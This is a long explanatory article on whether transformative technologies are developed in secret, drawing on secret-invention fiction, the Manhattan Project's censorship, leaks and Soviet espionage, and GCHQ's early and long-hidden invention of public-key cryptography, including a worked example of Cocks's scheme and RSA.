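# Are transformative technologies developed in secret? Secrecy, leaks and gradual progress from the atomic bomb to AI

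## What is the story of the secret breakthrough, and how can it be tested?

The secret breakthrough is a familiar plot in science fiction and a common idea of how technology changes the world. A person, company or government secretly builds something far beyond what anyone else has, then reveals it by using it. The invention is usually a transformative technology, meaning one that changes what states, firms or people can do on a large scale. Nuclear weapons are the standard real example. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, is a less dramatic one.

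The plot has some basis in fact. The United States built the atomic bomb under heavy secrecy during the Second World War, and governments have since hidden codes, aircraft and satellites. Companies routinely keep laboratory work secret, and AI developers train models that outsiders cannot yet use. How closely such cases match the plot matters in practice, because watching published research and rival laboratories is a good way to prepare for world-changing technologies only if they usually give some warning before they arrive.

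### The story in novels and films

Jules Verne worked out the logistics of building an invention in secret better than most later writers of such stories. In his *20000 Leagues Under the Seas* (1869–70), ships of several nations meet something huge and fast at sea, and in 1867 it tears a hole in a Cunard liner. The narrator, a Paris naturalist named Aronnax, considers whether it could be a submarine but decides that it is a giant narwhal. He reasons that a private person could hardly build such a submarine in secret, and that a nation under constant watch by its rivals certainly could not.

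He is wrong. Captain Nemo, a very rich engineer, ordered the keel from Creusot in France, the engine from Krupp in Prussia, the hull plates from Liverpool and other parts from Glasgow, London, Paris, Sweden and New York, and gave each supplier a different name. His own workmen assembled the vessel on a deserted islet and burned the traces. Security officials would call this compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. But Verne's submarine still builds on existing technology. Nemo mentions that designers in London had already adopted the cigar-shaped hull for similar projects, and his batteries are a known type. Only Nemo can draw such enormous power from them, and Aronnax cannot work out how he does it even after seeing the engine.

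Wells's *The Invisible Man* (1897) has a lone inventor instead of a team. Griffin, an impoverished demonstrator at a provincial college, finds a way to lower the refractive index of a body to that of air, so that light passes straight through it. He tells nobody, because he suspects his professor of stealing ideas and wants to become famous all at once. He writes the important parts of his notes in cipher.

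Wells is unusually frank about the difficulties of working in secret. After three years Griffin runs out of money and robs his father to continue. In his London lodgings a neighbour hears the cat he is experimenting on, and the landlord, who has noticed the vibration of a gas engine, comes up to look around. Griffin smashes the apparatus and sets fire to the house. The invention also works rather badly. On his first outing he stumbles on the stairs because he cannot see his feet, a man with a basket walks into him, and he freezes because it is January and he has to go naked. A dog smells him, and two boys notice the muddy prints of his bare feet.

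In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a government makes the secret breakthrough. A team under the computer expert Charles Forbin builds a machine inside the Rocky Mountains to control the American nuclear arsenal. In the film, the President tells the world about it only when it is running. Almost at once, the machine detects a Soviet counterpart that the Americans knew nothing about. So two large projects have stayed secret and finished at nearly the same time.

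Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) goes back to the near-solitary inventor. The head of a search-engine company has built a humanoid robot in a remote house, and he brings in one of his programmers, under a confidentiality agreement, to judge whether it can pass for a thinking being. The programmer later finds recordings of earlier models. The robot is the latest of a series, but only its maker has seen the series. (A film with much the same premise, *Uncanny*, had its festival premiere ten days after *Ex Machina* opened in British cinemas. The inventor in that one has been out of sight for a decade.)

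Four works are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau (2003), in *Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses*, analysed 222 films for stereotypes of science and scientists, and Weingart (2006), in *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film*, returned to the same material. About a fifth of the films show science as a secret activity in a private basement. The secret laboratory typically belongs to one scientist with at most one assistant, and robotics is the field the films most often link with secrecy. These figures are rough because the researchers chose films largely by availability, students did most of the coding, and the team seldom checked whether two coders agreed.

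Weingart traces the basement laboratory in films to the alchemist, and notes that film scientists hide because they feel misunderstood or because their experiments are illegitimate. On that reading, the hidden laboratory is a sign to the audience that the research is wicked. It need not reflect anyone's considered view of how laboratories work, and Weingart concedes that researchers know almost nothing about how such films affect public opinion.

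One fiction writer, worried about plausibility, asked on a forum, *Is there a precedent for inventing a new technology many years before anyone else?* The plot needed a corporation to create genetically modified humans in secret, 50 to 100 years before anyone else, and the writer wanted a historical example. After a long search, the writer had found only cases of several teams working on the same thing. The question is useful mainly for its figure of 50 to 100 years, which shows how large a lead the story can require.

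### The opposite story

Wells also wrote the counter-example, *The World Set Free* (1914), which imagines atomic energy and atomic bombs and in which the science is public from the start. The dedication acknowledges that long passages come from a chapter of the chemist Frederick Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium*. In the novel, a professor tells a packed Edinburgh lecture hall how much energy a bottle of uranium oxide holds and that nobody yet knows how to release it. A chemist named Holsten finds out how in 1933. He briefly thinks that he should not publish, and that some secret association of wise men should look after the discovery until the world is ready. He gives up the idea because he thinks somebody else would be doing the same work within twenty years even if he burned his papers.

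Everything that follows happens in the open. Newspapers discuss the discovery. The first practical engine does not appear until 1953, competing designs soon follow, and the inventors end up in court over patents. When war comes, both sides have atomic bombs of nearly the same design.

The bombs still come as a shock in the novel, even though it is common knowledge that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Governments carry on as before, and even the airmen who drop the first bombs have never seen one work, because the makers had tested the explosive only in tiny quantities. Wells's characters are astonished by a technology whose principles anyone could have read about, whereas the secret-laboratory plot ties surprise to secrecy. Public surprise, in 1945 or at any other date, is therefore not by itself evidence that somebody kept a secret.

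### Six claims

Taken apart, the story of the secret breakthrough makes six claims, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

1. Outsiders do not know that the project exists. A newspaper item, a budget line or a foreign intelligence file from before the first use would count against this.
2. The team is small. Here the answer depends on whom one counts. Nemo has a crew, but he also has foundries and workshops in five countries. Whether a small hidden group could build a decisive AI system is a dispute of the present day.
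3. There are no visible precursors. The evidence lies in earlier papers, patents and devices, and in whether the new thing performs far better than the trend before it would have predicted. The chain of earlier, usually public, advances from which a technology grew is its incremental lineage.
4. The first version is already decisive. One has to look at what the first working version did in use, and at how many improvements it needed before it changed the outcome of anything. Griffin's invention fails this test within minutes. *Ex Machina* passes it only by keeping the earlier models off stage.
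5. No rival is close. The evidence is the date at which somebody else had an equivalent, which may come to light decades later. *Colossus* breaks with the usual story here.
6. The world learns of the technology only when its developer uses it. An announcement, a leak or a correct public guess before that date would count against the claim.

Some of these claims can be true of a project while others are false. A government might employ a hundred thousand people on a project, base it on published physics, and still keep the public entirely ignorant of it. Some of the claims even make others less likely. A team small enough to keep quiet may be too small to build something decisive at the first attempt, which is roughly Griffin's trouble with money. Calling a whole project "secret" or "not secret" therefore leaves out most of what one would want to know.

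### What is secret, and from whom

Four things about a technology can be secret: the underlying science, the existence of the project, what the device can do, and how it works. In *20000 Leagues*, much of the science is in print, but the project is unknown. Ships' logbooks around the world record the vessel's speed, though nobody knows it is a vessel. Even a guest on board doesn't learn how the engine produces its power. The science behind Wells's bombs is public, but even the people carrying them are uncertain what the bombs will do in practice.

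Under complete secrecy, outsiders do not know that a project exists, what it aims to do, or what it has achieved until the developer uses or announces the technology. The underlying science can still be public. Developers probably settle for partial disclosure much more often, revealing, for example, a result or a capability but withholding the method. A company might demonstrate a machine but refuse to open the casing. The demonstration still helps competitors, because once they know that a problem can be solved, they can spend money on it with less fear that it is impossible.

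A leak is information that reaches outsiders against the developer's wishes, through the press, spies, departing staff or accident. The throb of Griffin's gas engine was a small leak. An outsider can also infer what a hidden project must be doing from the open literature, without receiving anything from inside it, as the writer Cleve Cartmill did in "Deadline", a 1944 magazine story about an atomic bomb. The difference matters to a security officer because stricter guards and tighter vetting can stop leaks but not inference.

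A project can also be secret from some groups but not others. Fiction focuses on secrecy from the public, which is probably the easiest group to keep a secret from because most people are not looking. Rivals are looking, and they have experts who can interpret a fragment of information. A hostile intelligence service can know about a project that the public in the project's own country has never heard of. Allies may know that a project exists but have no access to its designs, or may share the work and later be shut out.

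Developers may also keep their work secret from their own government, a possibility that is easy to forget. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky note that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived some very radical inventions, including satellites and the internet. They ask whether those agencies innovate because of their secrecy or in spite of it. They use a principal–agent model, which describes mathematically how a superior delegates work to people with aims of their own. In the model, a research team can choose to test and build prototypes in secret or in public. Secrecy may appeal to the team partly because superiors cannot shelve an odd-looking idea that they have not heard of. Secrecy of that sort is little evidence of what a foreign rival knew.

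Pairing each of the four layers with each of the four audiences gives sixteen questions about any project, and the answers change over time. Few historical records are good enough to answer all sixteen. But asking them helps avoid the common mistake of concluding that the enemy didn't know something because voters or legislators didn't.

### How long a secret lasts and how far ahead it puts its owner

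Two lengths of time are easy to confuse. Time to disclosure runs from the first working version until outsiders know that the technology exists. Lead time runs from the first working version until an independent group has an equivalent. If $t_0$ is the date of the first working version, $t_k$ the date at which outsiders know of it and $t_r$ the date at which another group has one as good, then

$$\text{time to disclosure} = t_k - t_0, \qquad \text{lead time} = t_r - t_0.$$

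Neither $t_k$ nor $t_r$ determines the other. Suppose a firm builds a new kind of battery in January 2000 and tells nobody. In June 2001 a foreign laboratory independently builds one just as good and also keeps it secret. In January 2025 a retired engineer reveals the firm's battery in her published memoirs. The time to disclosure is 25 years, and the lead time is 17 months. For most of those 25 years the firm's directors could have believed that no one else had such a battery, and a historian who had only the memoirs would believe it too.

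Conversely, a laboratory could announce its success on the day it happened, making the time to disclosure zero, and still stay ahead for eight years because nobody else had the factories or the skilled staff. None of that lead would be due to secrecy.

Both measures depend on some judgement. "First working version" can be read in several ways. Griffin makes a scrap of wool vanish, then most of a cat, then himself, and Holsten's experiment with a speck of bismuth comes twenty years before a usable engine. Moving $t_0$ from the laboratory demonstration to the usable product can shorten a lead by years or eliminate it. "Independent" here means outside the developer's control, so the other group may have done its own work or used stolen drawings. The difference matters because better security could have lengthened the lead only if the drawings were stolen.

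A harder problem is that historians can date only the secrets that eventually came out. The record omits failed projects that stayed classified and that no one involved talked about, as well as any successes that are still secret. This makes secrets look more likely to leak than they are. But a secret kept until a dramatic unveiling makes a better book than one that leaked through a trade magazine, so the famous cases may make secret breakthroughs seem more common than they are.

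## How secret was the atomic bomb project?

When people talk about a secret breakthrough, most have in mind the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs. According to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, the head of the US wartime censorship office called it the "best-kept single secret of the war" in the *New York Times* of 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. By then Soviet intelligence had known for almost four years that the British and Americans were thinking about such a bomb.

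### Fission in the newspapers

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch in Scandinavia, established that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two, releasing a great deal of energy. If this process, called fission, also frees two or three neutrons that split other nuclei, it can spread as a chain reaction. A slow chain reaction could run a power station, and a very fast one would be a bomb.

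News of nuclear fission spread partly through ordinary newspapers. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) recount in *Nuclear Fission* that the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez read about it in the *San Francisco Chronicle* during a haircut and rushed out before the barber had finished. Talk of explosives began within weeks. At the end of April 1939, Niels Bohr told a meeting of the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. In May, William Laurence of the *New York Times* said a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles across. In June, Siegfried Flügge, in Berlin, published a calculation that the energy would be released in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in an exceedingly violent explosion.

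In 1939, anyone could read about the idea of an atomic bomb in a newspaper, and Badash and colleagues conclude that the possibility of one was common knowledge. But few physicists expected anyone to build one soon. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and Bohr thought that separating enough of it would take "the entire efforts of a country".

### The physicists' own censorship

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about chain reactions since 1933, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing before any government had asked them to. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the events from private papers and interviews. When Szilard suggested this to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi later gave way, and by early April Szilard and his friends had persuaded Bohr, two leading British physicists, a rival laboratory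 in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*.

They still needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris to agree. The French refused for several reasons, including news-agency reports that wrongly suggested the important results were already public in America. On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission frees between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Within days physicists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments, which began to look into uranium.

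A second attempt at secrecy went better. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the Wisconsin physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission, and a committee of scientists held back the sensitive ones. Breit did this without instructions from any official. Szilard had already persuaded individual authors to withhold some important results. One was the prediction by Louis Turner, at Princeton, that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Another was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor.

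German physicists measured carbon later that year and got the wrong answer. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is probably the best argument for scientific secrecy in this story, though it depends on a German mistake nobody in America could have counted on.

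Other useful work was still published, including a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, on how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. He and Frisch then used the method in a secret memorandum to show that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. The historian David Holloway notes in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that two Soviet physicists started from the same paper and arrived at a figure of 10 kilograms in 1941.

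### Hiding 130,000 people

The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. His three main sites were far apart: Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs; Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium; and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. About 130,000 people took part, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, most of them did not know what their work was for.

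Groves compartmentalised the project more strictly than was usual even in the military. Henry Smyth, a physicist who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, considers the separation of the sites the most successful part of the policy. Plenty of rumours circulated about Oak Ridge and Hanford, where tons of material went in and grams came out, but very few people at either place knew that other sites existed. Wellerstein adds that even Soviet intelligence learned very little about Hanford.

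Press censorship was voluntary. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, who ran the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, fission or anything equivalent. He could rebuke an editor who ignored him but could not impose a fine. The officer in charge at Hanford promised newspapers the story as soon as he could release it if they kept silent until then. Intelligence officers also summoned the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper over a profile of Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work there. The editor later called this preposterous, since anyone who had lunch in the university's dining hall could see Fermi and Szilard there.

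### Loose talk and the *Cleveland Press*

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* gives figures from the project's official history. From September 1943 on, security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leakage and took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for classified material. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents, and some were hardly leaks at all. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in minute quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

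The figure of 1,500 is a poor measure of what an enemy could have learned, because it includes a lot of gossip and leaves out whatever the officers never noticed, such as the spies at Los Alamos.

The worst leak in the press came from Jack Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press* who had visited New Mexico on holiday. On 13 March 1944 he published an article headlined "Forbidden City", which described a guarded town of 5,000 to 6,000 people at Los Alamos and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. Raper had heard that no mechanic there ever got to finish a piece of work. Some locals thought that Oppenheimer was preparing chemical weapons, and others talked of tremendous explosions. Raper's favourite rumour was about a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

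Raper's article never mentioned atoms, but Wellerstein ranks it as the worst press leak because of what a spy could have done with it. It gave the name and approximate location of a secret laboratory, and described a size and strict compartmentalisation that hinted at the laboratory's importance. A spy could have inferred from Oppenheimer's name that the work involved theoretical physics, and the explosions the article reported were probably real tests. Yet Raper may have had no informant. The head of security at Los Alamos thought that Raper had combined Santa Fe gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*, and that nobody could have prevented it. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Censors stopped *Time* magazine from running a related story.

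If anyone in Germany or Japan read the article, they don't seem to have done much with it. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck, because many other clues were available. German espionage was also weak. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, the authorities caught most German spies quickly and none got inside the project. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's article suggests that a spy would have had no special reason to pick out a laboratory in the desert, since the United States had dozens of other secret projects.

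German physicists heard rumours of an Allied bomb project, but their own government had in effect decided not to build a bomb, and they had a poor idea of how much material one would need. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known of them, was interned in a bugged English house when he heard the BBC's report on Hiroshima, and at first he did not believe it. The Germans' surprise came partly from their technical misjudgement rather than from American secrecy.

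### What outsiders worked out

The censorship itself was a clue that the project existed. Georgy Flyorov (often spelled Flerov), a young Soviet physicist in military training, noticed in the middle of the war that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be a secret project, according to Holloway's account as retold in The New York Review of Books, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. In another letter that year he sent Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet project, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Whether Stalin ever saw his letter is unclear, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence already had much better information by then, so Flyorov's correct inference may have changed very little.

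In July 1941 John W. Campbell, an American science-fiction editor, also remarked on the silence in the popular magazine *PIC* and speculated about what the country's physicists were doing. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, finds the article a mixture of good guesses and errors. Campbell identified the right isotope, and the scientists he featured, Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence, were working on it. But he placed Bohr in Princeton when Bohr was in occupied Denmark, and he expected the weapon to be radioactive dust.

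Campbell also contributed to Cartmill's "Deadline", a story published in Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1944, the same month as Raper's article. In the story, a commando has to destroy a uranium-235 bomb before the Sixa can use it against the Seilla ("Axis" and "Allies" spelled backwards). Agents from the Manhattan Project's security division asked where the idea had come from (Berger 1984). Cartmill told them that most of the technical material came from Campbell's letters, and Campbell persuaded them that it was all available in public libraries.

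That was not quite his only source. In January 1940 he had told the writer Robert Heinlein that he had just spent half a day with the nuclear researchers at Columbia. American physicists were still publishing on fission then, so the visit was hardly a leak. *Old Legends* (Benford, 1995) notes that Cartmill's bomb would not have worked, but Cartmill did identify separating uranium-235 as the main problem.

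Neither man could have worked out when the bomb would be ready. Quite a few people guessed that somebody was building one, but Wellerstein thinks the biggest surprise was that the US government had committed itself to having one by 1945 rather than, say, 1950. A reader of physics journals could estimate whether a bomb was possible, but not how much a government was prepared to spend on it.

### What the spies delivered

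The first Soviet report of Anglo-American talk about a bomb dates from September 1941, according to OSTI, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official. A month later Moscow received the MAUD report, in which six British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Nobody in Moscow acted on it at first. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran intelligence and the police, suspected a trap because the material was so good.

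Soviet intelligence at first had little luck recruiting inside the American project and for a couple of years learned about it mainly through Britain, the historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project. It later got information from inside Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British contingent, worked in the Theoretical Division. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and explained why its design was so complicated. Plutonium from a reactor contains impurities that undergo fission spontaneously, so a bomb that fired one piece into another would go off too early. The solution was implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test and had not known about the problem of spontaneous fission.

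Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also sent material on implosion. None of the three knew that the others were spying, so Moscow could check their accounts against one another. In 2019 two historians identified a fourth spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

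Kurchatov could not tell his own colleagues about any of this. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and gained a great reputation for scientific intuition (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

Historians can only estimate how much time the spies saved. OSTI puts it at 12 to 18 months at least, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, copied the American plutonium design because its builders were under pressure to finish quickly. But they needed more than a design, and Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy delayed the Soviet project most. In 1945 Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved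 a year on the first reactor.

### Which parts stayed secret

The censorship director's boast was true of some parts of the project and some audiences. The underlying science was mostly public. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Hans Bethe, one of the project's leading physicists, held that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets at all. Withholding results, as physicists did in 1940, could slow a rival down but could not hide that a bomb was worth considering.

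The public did not learn that the project existed until August 1945, three weeks after the first test on 16 July. The news astonished most of the project's own workers. In Washington, though, it was something of an open secret that the army was working on an atomic super-weapon. The Soviet leadership knew about the project years before there was a working bomb, and Stalin seems to have learned of it long before Harry Truman did.

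Fewer people knew what the bomb could do. Soviet agents reported in advance that the test was due around 10 July 1945, with an expected yield equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was several times higher. Stalin therefore already knew about the weapon when Truman hinted at it at the Potsdam conference that month. But Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Hiroshima still shocked Stalin, and that no document shows Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. In May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Despite years of successful espionage, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority only two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on it in one way or another.

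Official secrecy lasted longest about how to build the bomb. Three days after Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a technical history by Henry Smyth. It was only a partial disclosure, as Smyth was vague about bomb design and barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, explains that officials released the report partly to show project scientists what they could safely discuss.

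Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar during the war, compared Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project with the pre-war literature. By early 1946 they had described implosion in a draft of a book. A naval officer from Los Alamos suspected that they had picked up hints from former staff there. Groves made them cut the passage, and implosion remained classified until 1951, two years after the Soviet Union tested an implosion bomb.

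The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. If OSTI's lower estimates are right, keeping out every spy would have extended that lead to between five and six years. Secrecy towards the Soviet Union had largely failed, so most of the four years must have come from other advantages, such as an earlier start, intact industry and Groves's control of 97% of the world's known uranium.

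American forecasters still got the date of the first Soviet test wrong. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely time. The Soviet government did not announce the test, and the public learned of it from Truman 25 days later. The United States had only just finished building a system to detect such explosions from a distance. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway says he believes the Soviet bomb might have remained secret without that system.

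## Were important discoveries in cryptography kept completely secret?

A mathematical discovery needs no uranium or factories, so it should be much easier to hide than a bomb. The best evidence for complete secrecy comes from cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. In the early 1970s, three employees of the British government invented public-key cryptography, and the government did not admit it for 24 years. At about the same time, code designers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack codes, which academic researchers did not work out until the late 1980s.

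### Three inventors at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces had trouble managing the vast quantities of keys they needed. A key is secret information that sender and receiver share to scramble and unscramble messages. In 1969 the armed forces asked James Ellis, who worked at the British signals-intelligence agency, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), to look into the problem. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), Ellis's colleagues thought him brilliant but never put him in charge of an important research group.

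Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secret communication required a shared secret, until he came across a 1944 report from the Bell telephone company. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should put random noise on the line, so that the sender would need no key. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know what the noise was and could subtract it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether the same could be done with ordinary coded messages, and proving within minutes that it could.

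The proof uses three enormous look-up tables, which do not need to be kept secret. The receiver picks a random number $k$, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, $x$. The sender looks up $x$ and the message together in the second table and sends back the entry, $z$. The receiver then finds the message by looking up $z$ and $k$ in the third. An eavesdropper who intercepts $x$ and $z$ would have to work backwards through the tables, which is infeasible if they are big enough, but tables that big are also infeasible to build. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) describes a version in which even the smallest table has $2^{100}$ entries.

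Ellis wrote this up in January 1970. GCHQ's chief mathematician found no flaw in the idea but could not see how to use it, and three years of studies produced nothing useful. In September 1973, GCHQ hired Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist from Cambridge. About six weeks later, his mentor mentioned Ellis's idea to him as a curiosity. Cocks found a practical method in half an hour, unaware that others had been trying for years.

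Malcolm Williamson, an old school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, thought the result too good to be true. He spent an evening looking for a flaw and found a second method. By the autumn of 1974 he had a simpler one, in which two people agree publicly on a small number $x$ and a large number $q$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends the remainder of $x^a$ on division by $q$, and the other does the same with a secret number $b$. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of $x^{ab}$, which they can use as a key.

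### Cocks's scheme and RSA

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding them again from their product is very hard. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, turned this into a code in three steps. ("Mod $n$" below means the remainder on division by $n$.)

1. The receiver picks two primes, $p$ and $q$, such that $p$ does not divide $q-1$ and $q$ does not divide $p-1$, and publishes only their product, $n = pq$.
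2. The sender turns the message, a number $m$ smaller than $n$, into $c = m^n \bmod n$.
3. The receiver finds $p'$ such that $pp'$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $q-1$, and $q'$ such that $qq'$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p-1$. Then $c^{p'}$ gives the message modulo $q$, and $c^{q'}$ gives it modulo $p$. Together these determine $m$.

Take $p = 5$ and $q = 7$, so that $n = 35$, and let the message be 3. The sender computes

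$$c = 3^{35} \bmod 35 = 12.$$

The receiver needs $p' = 5$, because $5 \times 5 = 25$ leaves 1 on division by 6, and $q' = 3$, because $7 \times 3 = 21$ leaves 1 on division by 4. Then

$$12^5 \bmod 7 = 3, \qquad 12^3 \bmod 5 = 3.$$

The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves remainder 3 in both cases is 3 itself.

This works because of Fermat's little theorem, a seventeenth-century result. It implies that two powers of a number leave the same remainder when divided by a prime $q$ if their exponents differ by a multiple of $q-1$. The receiver has in effect raised the message to the power $pp'q$. Both $pp'$ and $q$ leave remainder 1 when divided by $q-1$, so the result leaves the same remainder as the message itself when divided by $q$.

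An eavesdropper sees 35 and 12 and can easily split 35 into 5 and 7, but with primes hundreds of digits long nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Cocks estimated that the legitimate users' work grows only as a small power of the logarithm of $n$, and the eavesdropper's roughly as $n^{1/4}$. (Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factorise, which is one reason why keys have become longer.)

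In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the scheme now known as RSA. The receiver again publishes $n = pq$, but also chooses a public exponent $e$ and a private exponent $d$ such that $ed$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. The sender computes $m^e \bmod n$, and the receiver raises the result to the power $d$. Cocks's scheme is the special case $e = n$. In the example above, $d$ would be 11, and $12^{11} \bmod 35$ is again 3. Ellis called the differences superficial, but acknowledged that being able to choose a small $e$ makes encryption simpler.

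### Twenty-four years of secrecy, three years of lead

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University made the idea public at a conference in June 1976, before they had a working method. According to Cocks, Ellis responded, "They are where I started in 1969." In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to go further. Bomgardner notes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that they found a working method a month later. Their method, to which Ralph Merkle also contributed, was essentially Williamson's second one. Williamson wrote it up only that August, nearly two years after he had thought of it.

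| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A method based on factorising | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| A shared key from public messages | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 2 years |

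GCHQ could keep its own staff quiet, but it could not stop outsiders from working on the same problem. Civilians now needed to distribute keys over computer networks, and the number theory required was in textbooks. This was a case of multiple discovery, in which separate groups make the same discovery independently. Once RSA was public in 1977, GCHQ had no lead left to protect, and for the next twenty years its secrecy mainly concealed who had made the discovery first.

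Even insiders were unsure which ideas only they knew. In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried in a classified journal that outsiders would discover ideas previously known "(as we suppose) only to us".

Britain had a similar experience with Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine that Tommy Flowers built at the Post Office research station. It was running by early 1944, and the British government kept it secret until the 1970s. But the Americans who built ENIAC, a more general electronic computer, knew nothing of Colossus and showed their machine to the press in February 1946. Open projects then developed the modern computer, although a few of the British pioneers, such as Alan Turing and Max Newman, knew from their wartime codebreaking work that large electronic machines could work.

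The British work on public-key cryptography was not completely secret before it was announced in 1997. The NSA knew of it by October 1976. By the early 1980s Diffie had heard a rumour about it, and in September 1982 he visited Ellis in Cheltenham, where they went to a pub. In Singh's version, Diffie asked Ellis how he had invented public-key cryptography, and after a long pause Ellis whispered that "you people did much more with it than we did". In his own classified memo, which Bomgardner summarises, Ellis wrote that they each drank three pints of strong cider and that Diffie was befuddled, but he recorded no admission. He had an obvious reason to leave an indiscretion out of a report to his employers. Even if Ellis admitted nothing, the rumour had reached one of the few people able to judge it 15 years before the announcement.

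GCHQ considered publishing in 1984 but decided against it during the row over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. It changed its mind in 1997 because Cocks was due to give a conference talk about RSA to experts, and under the existing policy he would have had to lie if anyone asked whether he had invented it. GCHQ let him tell the story on 18 December, 23 days after Ellis died. It had also put Ellis's history on the web, and by 16 December a link was circulating on a cryptography mailing list, in a message that Blaze (1997) headed *secret history of the development of PK crypto*.

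### Why GCHQ made little use of it

Cocks's explanation is that 1970s technology was not good enough. GCHQ looked into building a system and preferred Williamson's method for engineering reasons, but it also worried about authentication, or how to be sure who is at the other end. According to Cocks, Ellis learned how to solve this from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. The point about technology is believable, because people outside GCHQ also took years to build anything. Experimental hardware appeared in about 1980 and commercial products from about 1985.

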